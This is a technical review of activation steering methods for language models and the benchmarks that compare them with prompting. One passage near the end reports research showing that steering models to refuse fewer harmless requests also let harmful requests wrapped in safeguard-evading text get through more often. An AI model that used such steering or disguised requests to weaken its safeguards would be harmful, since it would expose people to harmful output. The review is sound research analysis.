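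The training method may have encouraged the bend, because the diversity penalty applies only to the last step. A push that helps with every concept, such as one towards GPT-4o mini's way of writing, is penalised in that step but not in earlier ones. This favours paths that start together and separate later, as they do in the plots. Measuring the paths of the version trained without the penalty could test this explanation.

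The evidence that FLAS's edits vary between tokens is stronger, because it concerns the end points that the language model receives. On held-out concepts, the average cosine similarity between edits at different positions was 0.294, whereas HyperSteer's single vector would give 1. This shows only that FLAS varies its edits. HyperSteer reached 0.934 on the 9B model with the same vector at every token, so variation may improve steering without being essential.

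### How new are the held-out concepts?

A score on held-out concepts measures how well a method handles unfamiliar requests only if those concepts are unlike the ones in training. FLAS draws its 500 held-out concepts at random from AxBench's pool of about 16,000, so they are the same kind of machine-written label as the training concepts.

Some of these labels are nearly identical. The examples in *Beyond Steering Vector* include "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". They also include "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", which resembles "instances of specific time references or moments within the text", one of the held-out concepts that Sun and colleagues list. Jafari and colleagues prepared their training data from the same pool and did not remove duplicates.

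A random split does little to keep close relatives of the held-out descriptions out of the training set. If a held-out description has one close relative in the pool, there is about a 97 per cent chance that it is among the 15,500 training concepts. With two or more, at least one is almost certainly there. Neither FLAS nor HyperSteer includes a measurement of how similar the held-out descriptions are to the nearest training ones, so it isn't clear how much of the performance depends on close relatives. Some of it might, since FLAS became better and more consistent as the number of training concepts grew.

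The held-out scores are still somewhat informative. The methods have to handle new wording and new questions, and HyperSteer's scores fell by 0.134 and 0.157 from held-in to held-out concepts, so the split presents some difficulty. But the scores are weak evidence about requests that differ in kind from the training descriptions, such as requests for a formal tone, a particular word or exactly three sentences. Users are more likely to ask for these than for references to Java interfaces.

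Jafari and colleagues tested MetaSteer on targets from outside the pool. On Gemma 2 2B, it made the model answer in a requested language more reliably than the best earlier method they tested, scoring 94.2 against 83.3. For personality traits, the two methods scored almost the same, 4.91 and 4.84 out of 5. Since MetaSteer puts an ordinary request such as "Respond in German" in the prompt, the model might have followed much of it without the extra training. FLAS and HyperSteer don't put such a request in the language model's prompt, so these results may not carry over to them.

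A stricter test could group similar descriptions and hold out whole groups. Or one could train on AxBench's pool and test on SteerEval's targets, which would also show whether a text-conditioned model can place "hooray" in a sentence.

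## Can several requirements be given to the model as one condition?

Adding one vector per requirement often fails, partly because engineers fit each vector separately. With UniSteer, a method from Shi and colleagues, someone who wants a concise, harmless answer that ends with a particular phrase puts all three requirements into one description, and a text-conditioned model computes a single edit from it. In tests with many requirements, this has produced at best a small improvement over the unsteered model.

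### Learning which activations go with a description

HyperSteer and FLAS learn from the steered model's output, since they are trained to make edits that raise the probability of the desired response. UniSteer learns from activations instead. Shi and colleagues run the frozen model over about 270,000 texts, record the residual stream at response tokens, and pair each recording with a description of the text, such as "Be helpful". If a text meets several requirements, the description lists them all. The texts come from AxBench, from datasets on personality traits, helpfulness and harmlessness, and from the dataset introduced in *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where each request contains many requirements.

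The network is trained by flow matching, a method that Shi and colleagues borrow from image generation. Each training step draws a vector of random noise, a₀, and mixes it with a recorded activation, a₁:

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁

The mixture is pure noise at time 0 and the recorded activation at time 1. In between, it moves at the constant velocity a₁ − a₀. The network v receives the mixture, the time, the description c, the layer and the token position, and has to predict that velocity:

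loss = average of ‖v(a_t, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

Suppose an activation is a single number. If the activation is 3 and the noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0 and the velocity is 4. If the activation is −3 and the noise is 1, the mixture is also 0, but the velocity is −4. The network receives the same input in both cases, so its best prediction is the average of the two velocities, weighted by how common each is. If 3 occurs three times as often as −3 under a given description, the prediction is 2.

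These averages form the velocity field. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) notes that following the exact field turns random noise into samples from the target distribution, and that the paths generally curve even though a straight line connects each training pair.

UniSteer learns which activations occur with a description, but its training doesn't test whether editing an activation changes the model's output. Difference-in-means has the same limitation, and on AxBench it scored far below vectors trained on the model's output.

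### Back under one description, forward under another

Generating an activation from pure noise would discard whatever the model was about to say. UniSteer edits the existing activation instead:

1. As the model writes, take the residual stream at a middle layer and treat it as the state at time 1.
2. Follow the flow backwards to time τ = 1 − λ, using a source description. The edit strength λ lies between 0 and 1.
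3. Follow the flow forwards from τ to 1, using the target description.
4. Put the result back into the residual stream and let the remaining layers continue.

At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 1 it returns fully to noise. FLAS needs no backward pass because its flow starts from the activation.

Shi and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance. In training, they sometimes replace the description with an empty one, so the network learns velocities with and without a description. When steering, they amplify the difference between the two velocities by a factor w. They tuned the number of steps and w for each model and benchmark. UniSteer needs no retraining for a new description, but a user would still have to choose these settings.

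### When the flow is only a fixed vector

The flow looks much more flexible than adding a vector, but in one simple case the two are the same. The following derivation is not from the UniSteer paper. Suppose that activations under every description have a Gaussian distribution with unit covariance (a spread of 1 in every direction, and no correlations), and that only their mean m depends on the description. The mixture at time t then has mean tm and spread

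s(t) = √((1 − t)² + t²)

In this case, the flow keeps every activation at the same distance from the mean, measured in units of the spread. Write m₁ for the source mean and m₂ for the target mean. Running an activation a back to time τ gives

b = τm₁ + s(τ)(a − m₁)

and running b forward under the target description gives

a' = m₂ + (b − τm₂)/s(τ)

Substituting the first line into the second leaves

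a' = a + (1 − τ/s(τ))(m₂ − m₁)

The shift doesn't depend on a, so every activation moves by the same fraction of the difference in means, as it would with a difference-in-means vector. That fraction is 0.6 per cent at λ = 0.1, 29 per cent at λ = 0.5 (where τ is 0.5 and s(τ) is 0.707), and 100 per cent at λ = 1.

If activations vary more in some directions than in others, but in the same way under both descriptions, the edit is still a fixed vector, though it no longer points along the difference in means. At λ = 0.5, it covers 55 per cent of the difference along a direction with a spread of 0.5 and only 11 per cent along one with a spread of 2. This could be an improvement, since a difference in means is less likely to be due to chance along directions where activations vary little.

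UniSteer can do more than a fixed vector only if the source and target activation distributions differ in more than their means. Suppose the source activations have mean 0 and spread 1, and the target activations have mean 4 and spread 0.5. At λ = 1, UniSteer moves an activation of 2 to 5, a shift of 3, and an activation of −2 to 3, a shift of 5. Shi and colleagues don't measure how much of UniSteer's edit a fixed vector could reproduce.

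Merging the requirements could help even if the flow amounts to a fixed vector. The mean for "concise and expert" comes from texts that are both, so it may differ from the sum of separate "concise" and "expert" vectors that partly cancel. An engineer could get the same benefit by computing a difference in means from texts that meet all the requirements. This would be a useful baseline, but it needs examples of each combination, whereas a text-conditioned model can attempt a combination it hasn't seen.

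If the source description is empty, guidance multiplies the shift in the same calculation by w. The settings for AxBench, λ = 0.6 with w between 50 and 70, would move an activation by 22 to 31 times the difference in means. Real activations aren't this simple, but with guidance that strong, the edited activation is unlikely to resemble those that occur naturally with the description. For combined requirements, λ was 0.1 and w was between 5 and 30, so the shift would be only 3 to 18 per cent of the difference in means.

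In that setting, Shi and colleagues took a single numerical step backward. At time 1, the exact velocity equals the activation, because the noise averages zero. A step of 0.1 therefore shrinks the activation by a tenth, whatever the source description is. The single step forward then makes the average shift about 1.2 per cent of the difference instead of 0.6 per cent, or 6 to 37 per cent with guidance, which is still a small edit.

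### Five and ten requirements

Guo and colleagues identified the requirements that each existing response met and added them to the original request. In one example, a bakery's promotional email must have a warm tone, mention local ingredients, run to four or five short paragraphs, and include "artisan breads" and "handmade bread" once each. Their ten-requirement test prompts contain the five requirements of the easier version plus five more.

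A script checks nine types of requirement, including length, keywords, the opening or closing words, and the absence of commas. A language model judges the others, such as tone and style. Shi and colleagues report only the script's results, so their scores leave out tone and style, which steering controls best. A response counts as a success only if it meets every requirement that the script checks. In the full dataset, the script can check about a third of the requirements (4.8 out of 13.4 per request). If the test prompts are similar, the score for ten requirements depends on only three or four of them.

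The table gives the percentage of successful responses. RepE adds a direction found by principal component analysis, and ODESteer moves the activation in several steps but has to be fitted to each target.

| Model and number of requirements | No steering | Difference-in-means (CAA) | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, five | 12.85 | 13.65 | 14.46 | 12.65 | 9.61 | 14.66 |
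| Llama 3.2 1B, ten | 5.62 | 5.82 | 5.82 | 5.22 | 3.61 | 6.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, five | 11.04 | 11.24 | 12.85 | 10.44 | 13.66 | 12.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ten | 5.02 | 5.22 | 4.82 | 4.81 | 5.04 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five | 21.49 | 20.68 | 21.29 | 20.06 | 15.06 | 21.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ten | 10.44 | 10.04 | 11.45 | 8.84 | 9.04 | 13.05 |

UniSteer has the best or joint-best score in five of the six rows. Its largest gain is 2.61 percentage points, with ten requirements on Qwen 2.5 7B. With five requirements on the same model, it gains nothing, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it scored close to or below the unsteered model at every guidance setting they tried. They suggest that editing can disturb a model that already follows the requirements.

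The paper gives no error bars for these results. Most of the percentages fit a test of 498 prompts, which would make the largest gain a rise from 52 successes to 65. Between two independent samples, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Both runs used the same prompts, so a sharper test is possible, but it requires knowing how many responses changed from success to failure under UniSteer, which the paper doesn't report. If that number were about 15 or fewer, the gain would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

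The consistency across models is better evidence than any single score. UniSteer did at least as well as no steering in all six rows, and it raised total successes from about 331 to about 376 out of 2,988. But the six results aren't independent, because the five- and ten-requirement prompts overlap. Shi and colleagues also tried six guidance settings for each row and don't say which prompts they used to choose among them. If they used the test prompts, picking the best of six would inflate the score.

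The unsteered score is uncertain. With five requirements, Guo and colleagues measured 21.5 per cent for unsteered Qwen 2.5 7B, the same as Shi and colleagues. With ten, Guo and colleagues measured 12.5 per cent, which is closer to UniSteer's 13.05 per cent than to the unsteered score of 10.44 per cent that UniSteer was compared with.

These results also give little evidence about whether steering can replace written requirements. Every prompt already states the requirements, so the test measures what a small edit adds to a prompt. UniSteer was also trained on RECAST data, and Guo and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same collection as their training data, so the training texts would have contained similar requirements in similar wording.

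The comparison with difference-in-means doesn't show that addition fails because of interference. Shi and colleagues fitted one direction for each type of requirement, such as "end with". Such a direction can't specify the phrase that a particular prompt requires, and neither could the vectors for required endings that Stolfo and colleagues tried. UniSteer, however, receives the exact phrase in its description. Adding the vectors also changed the scores by less than one point, up or down, whereas destructive interference should have lowered them noticeably.

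Fine-tuning does more on this test. Guo and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on their data and reached 17.0 per cent with ten requirements, or 19.0 after further training by reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested in 2025, scored only 25.5 per cent with five requirements and 21.0 with ten. The easier version may have only two requirements to check, so scores this low suggest that some requirements are badly worded or need luck to meet exactly. One sample requirement is "Incorporate 1 'The Civil Rights Act of 1964' into your answer."

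### One concept at a time

UniSteer's results are stronger with a single target. On AxBench, it scored 0.74 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for LoReFT. On Llama 3.2 1B, LoReFT scored 0.42 and UniSteer 0.36. Difference-in-means never scored above 0.14. Shi and colleagues trained LoReFT separately for the concepts it was tested on, so coming close to it with one shared network is an achievement.

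The test used only ten concepts with ten instructions each, and the paper again gives no error bars. The gaps of 0.06 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.08 on Qwen 2.5 7B could change with another ten concepts. Shi and colleagues trained UniSteer on AxBench data and don't say whether the ten concepts were held out from training. They also don't compare it with AxBench's prompting method, RePS or the other text-conditioned models. Compared with those methods' results on other language models, 0.74 would be a moderate score.

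For three unwelcome traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), UniSteer had the highest average trait score on every model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, though, its lead over difference-in-means was negligible (81.75 against 80.67). These averages exclude responses rated 40 or lower out of 100 for coherence, so a method can still get a high score even if it makes half its responses incoherent.

On TruthfulQA, UniSteer raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 85.91 to 90.80 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best result for that model. It also improved on the unsteered model in the other two cases, but a method fitted to truthfulness did better in each. TruthfulQA is the most independent of these tests because Shi and colleagues kept it out of the training data.

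UniSteer can also classify text. It runs an activation backward and forward through the flow, once under the description "toxic" and once under "non-toxic", and picks the description that reproduces the activation more closely. This was 80 to 85 per cent accurate on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. An exact flow would return the activation to its starting point under any description, so the method works only because the numerical steps are coarse. The resulting error is still informative because a coarse step forward pulls the activation towards what is typical for the description.

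### Does the edit reach the right tokens?

A description with several requirements may call for different edits at different points in the response. "Start with Dear" applies only to the first few tokens, while a warm tone applies to the whole response. To test whether UniSteer's edits vary in this way, Shi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for "start with" and measured its cosine similarity with the edit at each token. Edits at the beginning of the response were clearly more aligned with this direction than those in the middle or at the end.

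This shows that the edit varies with position in a sensible way, which a fixed vector can't do, but not that the variation helps. The cosine measures an edit's direction, not its size, and Shi and colleagues don't report whether the well-aligned edits made more responses start correctly. The pattern might also appear when the description contains no "start with" requirement, because the network receives the token's position and could have learned what the beginnings of responses generally look like. Comparing descriptions with and without that requirement would settle this.

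The start of a response is also the easiest case, because a program can count the tokens generated so far but not those remaining. An edit for "end with" has to detect from the activation that the response is nearly finished, so repeating the analysis for that requirement would be more informative.

Token position probably matters. Heyman and Vandeputte show that adding a constant vector can imitate a prompt only if the prompt's effect lies along a single direction and is equally large at every token. They measured effects for sycophancy and other behaviours and found that the size varied between tokens, so the second condition doesn't hold. Methods that bring every token to the same value along the vector don't imitate a prompt either, because they remove this variation.

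Position also changes how much steering a model can tolerate. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors in four arrangements and set a different maximum strength for each:

| Where the vector is added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of prompt and response | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
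| Every response token | 50 | 80 |

These are the highest values tested, not measured breaking points, but they differ more than 15-fold. A comparison between a method that edits the prompt and one that edits only the response is therefore hard to interpret unless each method's strength is tuned separately.

Applying a constant steering vector to more of the text doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. In attention, a prompt works by adding tokens that later tokens can draw on. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, for a given activation, shifting one existing token can produce exactly the same attention output as the prompt, and so can applying one shared shift to several tokens. When the activation changes, the match holds only if the change stays within a certain subspace, and steering more tokens can make that subspace smaller. The theorems concern shared shifts and don't cover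 methods like UniSteer, whose edit differs between tokens.

### A trained word for "and"

Another way to combine requirements is to keep a separate component for each and train another to join them. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) does this at the model's input. A steering token is a trained vector added after the user's question as if it were another word. For a short answer in Spanish, the model reads the question, a token for Spanish, a token meaning "and", and a token for a length of 10 to 50 words. This method doesn't edit the activations, so it is closer to a learned prompt than to activation steering.

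To train the Spanish token, they give one copy of the frozen model a written instruction to answer in Spanish and another copy the token. They adjust the token until the second copy's next-word probabilities match the first's. After training 15 such tokens for languages, lengths, letter case and numbers of sentences, they freeze them all and train the "and" token on pairs. A penalty keeps the "and" token nearly perpendicular to the tokens it joins, which makes it less likely to encode any one behaviour. They leave four behaviours out of this stage: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and exactly three sentences.

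The table shows how often Qwen3 8B met every requirement in combinations with at least one of those four behaviours.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vectors (CAA) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA modules | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
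| Steering tokens joined by the trained "and" | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The paper's text gives 59.6 instead of 59.5 for the trained "and". With three behaviours, the trained "and" nearly doubles the success of plain concatenation, although it was trained only on pairs. The same "and" token can be used for every combination, whereas jointly trained gates must be retrained for each one. A new behaviour still needs its own token, and Radevski and colleagues used 50,000 example prompts for each.

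The trained "and" succeeded on 83.1 per cent of three-way combinations of familiar behaviours, 24 points more than on the unfamiliar ones. Success with written instructions falls by 30 points on the same unfamiliar combinations, so most of the drop is probably not a failure to generalise. Some of these combinations are awkward in themselves, such as title case in German, which is hard to apply because German capitalises all its nouns.

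The collapse of difference-in-means may not be due to combining behaviours. Its responses got an average quality rating of 1.1 out of 5 even for pairs, which suggests badly damaged text. The paper gives single-behaviour scores only for tokens, instructions and the two together, so the vectors may have already failed at word counts and letter case individually.

The lead over written instructions is also fragile. Radevski and colleagues report sampling errors of only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but these don't include variation between training runs. On Qwen3 4B, the tokens scored 59.8, 53.4, 60.7 and 51.3 for three behaviours with penalty weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. Written instructions scored 55.6, so the tokens beat them at only two of the four settings. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, the tokens alone did about as well as instructions or slightly worse.

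Combining the tokens with written instructions is more reliable. With three behaviours, the combination beat instructions alone by 2.4 to 12.7 points on all seven models in the main comparison.

To test four behaviours at once, Radevski and colleagues added a token that makes Qwen3 14B wrap its answer in JSON, a structured data format. The tokens alone succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for instructions and 67.5 per cent for both together. Token order now mattered a great deal. For the same four behaviours, the gap between the best and worst orders averaged 60 percentage points with tokens alone and 19.5 with instructions.

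## Do the newer methods beat a prompt once side effects and unfamiliar inputs are counted?

AxBench, where FLAS outscored prompting on the smaller Gemma model, checks for side effects only by testing whether the answer stays on the subject and reads well. A steered model could pass both checks and still get more sums wrong, repeat more myths or refuse more harmless requests. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, a test suite that also covers these effects, and used it to compare 23 methods. None of the activation steering methods expressed concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing worse side effects.

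### Eleven side effects in one number

SteerScope tests 23 methods on 500 AxBench concepts with two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For comparison, the methods include LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 answers that show it and 72 that don't. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rates concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, as in AxBench. Both its ratings and human ones are noisy. When five people each rated 30 texts for AxBench, the judge's correlation with them was 0.58, and their correlation with one another was 0.57.

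To measure side effects, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the unsteered one on the same questions. Relevance and fluency are two of the eleven measures. Five others cover general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, format instructions and truthfulness. Two more cover social bias, and the last two are how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Each loss d is a fraction of the measure's full scale, and the composite score is the average:

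side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on its two-point scale and accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Each loss is a tenth of its scale, so each counts as 0.1. If nothing else changes, the average across the 11 measures is 0.2/11, or 0.018. A measure that improves has a negative d, which offsets losses on other measures.

### Comparing curves instead of settings

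For most methods, Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths and plotted the concept rating against the average side effect. The resulting curves are more informative than single points because they let methods be compared at the same concept gain. Suppose one method raises the concept rating by 1.2 with a side effect of 0.10, and another raises it by 0.9 with a side effect of 0.05. The first may look more harmful only because it was applied more strongly. If reducing its gain to 0.9 cuts its side effect to 0.03, it is the better method at that gain. If the side effect only falls to 0.08, the second method is better.

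A prompt has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. On each model, no activation method had both a higher concept rating and a lower average side effect than the prompt at any tested strength.

The closest rival was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement that edits every layer. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. In a smaller test of 50 concepts with English questions, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.41 points on the 9B model but lowered relevance by 0.20 and fluency by 0.10. The prompt raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.04 each. A-PSR still had the larger gain in AxBench's combined score (1.18 against 1.03), so it would rank first on that score alone.

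A-PSR is the better choice for someone who wants the strongest possible expression of a concept, regardless of side effects. But it had larger side effects than the prompt at every tested strength where it expressed the concept more, so turning it down doesn't remove this disadvantage. The result is less informative for weaker methods, since some of them don't reach the prompt's concept rating at any strength.

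A-PSR, the best activation method in the comparison, learns to copy a steering prompt's effect, so an engineer needs a prompt that works before training it. In the 50-concept test, A-PSR ran at 2 and 2.5 times its normal strength, which in effect made it an amplified copy of the prompt.

### Does the result depend on the weights?

Few users would give all eleven measures equal weight. A hospital, for example, might care far more about truthfulness than about format instructions. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each set whether any other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When every possible set of weights was equally likely, no other method beat the prompt on both in 99.8 per cent of draws on the 2B model and 99.9 per cent on the 9B model. When most of the weight tended to fall on a few measures, these shares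 dropped to 89 and 92 per cent.

The result doesn't depend on weighting all abilities equally. But some methods did less damage than the prompt to particular abilities, so someone who cares about only one or two might find a better method than the prompt.

An average can also hide a serious failure. An average side effect of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 points out of 100 on every measure, or a loss of 26 points on five of them and none on the rest. Improvements on some measures can also hide losses on others. On the 2B model, some weak edits raised the score for general knowledge. Reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain seems to have come from the direction of the edits rather than from a general benefit of small disturbances.

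The choice of tests may also favour prompts. Five of the eleven measures come from the probabilities of fixed answer options, so the model writes no text. A prompt that asks for references to gambling is unlikely to change the model's answer from B to C, whereas a steering vector changes the activations whatever the task. This advantage of prompts is real, but it matters less to someone who steers the model only when it is writing prose.

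### Trained edits usually do less damage

Methods that compute a direction from averages or other statistics generally had worse trade-offs than methods that train their edits. In the English test on the 2B model, difference-in-means raised the concept rating by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. ReFT-r1, a trained fixed vector, raised the concept rating by more than twice as much (0.68), with similar losses in relevance (0.32) and fluency (0.21). On the 9B model, HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 1.25 and difference-in-means by 0.46, again with similar losses.

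Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it gives the method feedback on the task. The kind of feedback also matters. Linear classifiers and ODESteer, which they count among the trained methods, learn only to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. On the 2B model, these two methods raised the concept rating by 0.11 and 0.04 respectively, less than difference-in-means did. As on AxBench, learning to detect a concept did little to help a method produce it.

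Training on the model's responses isn't always enough either. A plain vector trained on the next-token loss gained 0.71 on the 2B model but only 0.19 on the 9B model. AUSteer, which edits only selected dimensions and needs no training, did not measurably change either model's concept rating.

### The same concepts in four other languages

A user who steers a model with examples in English may still receive questions in Korean. To test this, Yang and colleagues took 50 concepts and put the same 20 questions for each to the models in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept the strength that had worked best in English. The gain is the rise in AxBench's combined score over the unsteered model in the same language, and the share kept is

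share kept = average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

| Method | English gain, 2B | Share kept, 2B | English gain, 9B | Share kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
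| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A weak method can still keep a high share of its gain in the other languages. On the 9B model, difference-in-means kept 88 per cent and FLAS kept only 70 per cent, but FLAS gained about twice as much in those languages (0.60 against 0.30).

On the 2B model, the two text-conditioned models, HyperSteer and FLAS, failed in different ways in the other languages. HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.80, as much as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency nearly tripled. Most methods followed a similar pattern, still producing the concept but in answers less relevant to the question. FLAS instead produced the concept much less, and its gain in the concept rating fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

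FLAS was designed to handle concepts absent from its training, but this didn't make it robust to new languages, possibly because it computes each edit from the current activation and a Korean sentence may produce activations unlike any in its training. That can't be the whole explanation, because A-PSR also sets its strength from the current activation and kept 92 per cent of its gain. Unlike A-PSR, though, FLAS has to get the direction of the edit right as well as the strength.

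Two details of the test may have hurt FLAS. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts instead of the 16,000 used for its best AxBench results, and more varied training might generalize better. They also ran it on the 2B model with a stopping time of 2.5, beyond the range of 0.5 to 2 used in training. On the 9B model, where the stopping time was 2, FLAS's concept gain fell only from 1.15 to 1.01.

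For methods that act at one layer, Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model but only 48 per cent through the 9B model. The better transfer on the 9B model may therefore come from steering at a relatively earlier point rather than from the model's size.

### How many examples does each method need?

A prompt needs no training examples, while the other methods had 144 per concept. Yang and colleagues cut that number to as few as six. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and difference-in-means kept a fairly large share of their full effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

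The size of the remaining gain also matters, because a large share of a small effect is still small. The table gives the gain in the combined score, averaged over five random choices of 24 examples per concept.

| Method | Type of edit | Gain, 2B | Gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | Fixed directions with trained gates | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | Per-behaviour module | 0.53 | 0.59 |
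| HyperSteer | Text-conditioned model | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| RePS | Trained fixed vector | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trained fixed vector | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Difference-in-means | Averaged fixed vector | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| FLAS | Text-conditioned model | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A-PSR still performs better than HyperSteer with 24 examples, although it loses more from having fewer examples. It probably gets more out of each example because it learns from the prompt's effect on the activations as well as from the text. The choice of examples also matters. On the 2B model, A-PSR's gain for a given concept had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across the five choices of examples.

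The type of edit doesn't reliably predict how much data a method needs, as the results for the two text-conditioned models on the 9B model show. FLAS may do somewhat better than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues kept the steering strength that had worked best with all the data. In its developers' own tests, FLAS needed a higher strength when trained on fewer concepts.

Counting examples per concept also understates how much data a text-conditioned model needs, because the model learns from all the training concepts together. But SteerScope doesn't measure how well HyperSteer and FLAS handle new descriptions, because it tests them on concepts they were trained on.

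### One strength for every condition

Engineers can't retune a deployed model's steering strength every time a user phrases something differently, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one strength per method for all its tests. It covers four kinds of fixed vector and none of the newer methods, so its results apply only to the older ones. The tests are multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy.

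To pass, a method must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, lose no more than 2 percentage points on general ability tests, and keep at least 80 per cent of its score under the worst change to the input. Ding and colleagues report all three results for refusal, using two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations controlled refusal on ordinary questions well enough to pass. Difference-in-means stayed within the 2-point limit on every model, while a vector taken from a trained classifier exceeded it on every model. Only difference-in-means on Gemma 7B kept at least 80 per cent of its score under the worst input change.

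Despite these failures, difference-in-means clearly had an effect on both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. To pass the first test, a method must raise the average probability of the target answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70. On Llama 2 7B, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77, which was too small a rise. On Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough rise but too low a final value.

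The third test has a more serious problem. It compares the steered model only with its own earlier score, so it can't separate a failure of steering from a failure to read the question. The most damaging change was to rewrite the question in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. The probability of the target answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, about what guessing between two options would give. Small models may be unable to read the encoded question. Gemma 7B passed mainly because its score was already close to chance. Falling from 0.58 to 0.48 keeps 83 per cent of the score, whereas falling from 0.77 to 0.51 keeps 66 per cent.

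Difference-in-means still worked fairly well under milder, more realistic changes. Relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2 changed its refusal scores by at most 0.05. Telling a model to adopt a particular stance lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14 on three models and did not change it on the fourth.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker safeguards

Some side effects appear only on inputs that resemble the ones the steering targets. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They tested five methods, including difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, and included training data meant to keep the models refusing harmful requests.

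The five methods mostly worked on ordinary inputs. The models answered more harmless requests, kept their general abilities in nearly all cases, and usually still refused plainly harmful requests. But when harmful requests came with text designed to get around a model's safeguards, safety scores fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for all five methods on all four models. The methods that reduced needless refusals the most tended to have the largest falls.

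According to Goyal and Daumé, this happens because disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised ones. Tests that used only ordinary harmful requests would have missed the problem. SteerScope's average could also hide it, since a loss of 30 points on one of eleven measures adds only 0.027 to the average.

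The study covers a single task and has no prompting baseline, so it doesn't show that a prompt would be safer. A prompt that tells a model to refuse less might also weaken its safeguards.

### How far does the prompt's advantage extend?

Yang and colleagues tested two small models from one family, both released in 2024. Their 23 methods don't include UniSteer or the jointly trained gates that outscored one-sentence prompts on combined behaviours. They also averaged scores over many questions, which can hide individual inputs on which steering backfires.

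The results also depend on which concepts are tested. AxBench mostly tests subjects to mention, and a prompt is a natural way to ask for a subject. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that adds one direction at one layer. The method lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions on all three models tested. This suggests that prompts have less of an advantage when the target is a way of behaving. However, the comparisons don't include SteerScope's full set of side effects, and the method's lead might shrink if they did.

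Inputs can also differ from the training examples in ways other than language. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that nearly all tests of steering use a single question and answer. In a long conversation, the model reads its own steered replies before writing the next one, so small errors could build up. A prompt's influence might also fade as the conversation grows. SteerScope doesn't test either possibility.

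The best practical argument for steering is still its adjustable strength, although rewording a prompt can also change how strongly it affects the output. On the 9B model, a blunt one-sentence prompt that demanded the concept even where it made no sense raised the concept rating by 1.45, compared with 1.08 for the more careful prompt. However, it also reduced relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.04 for the careful prompt.

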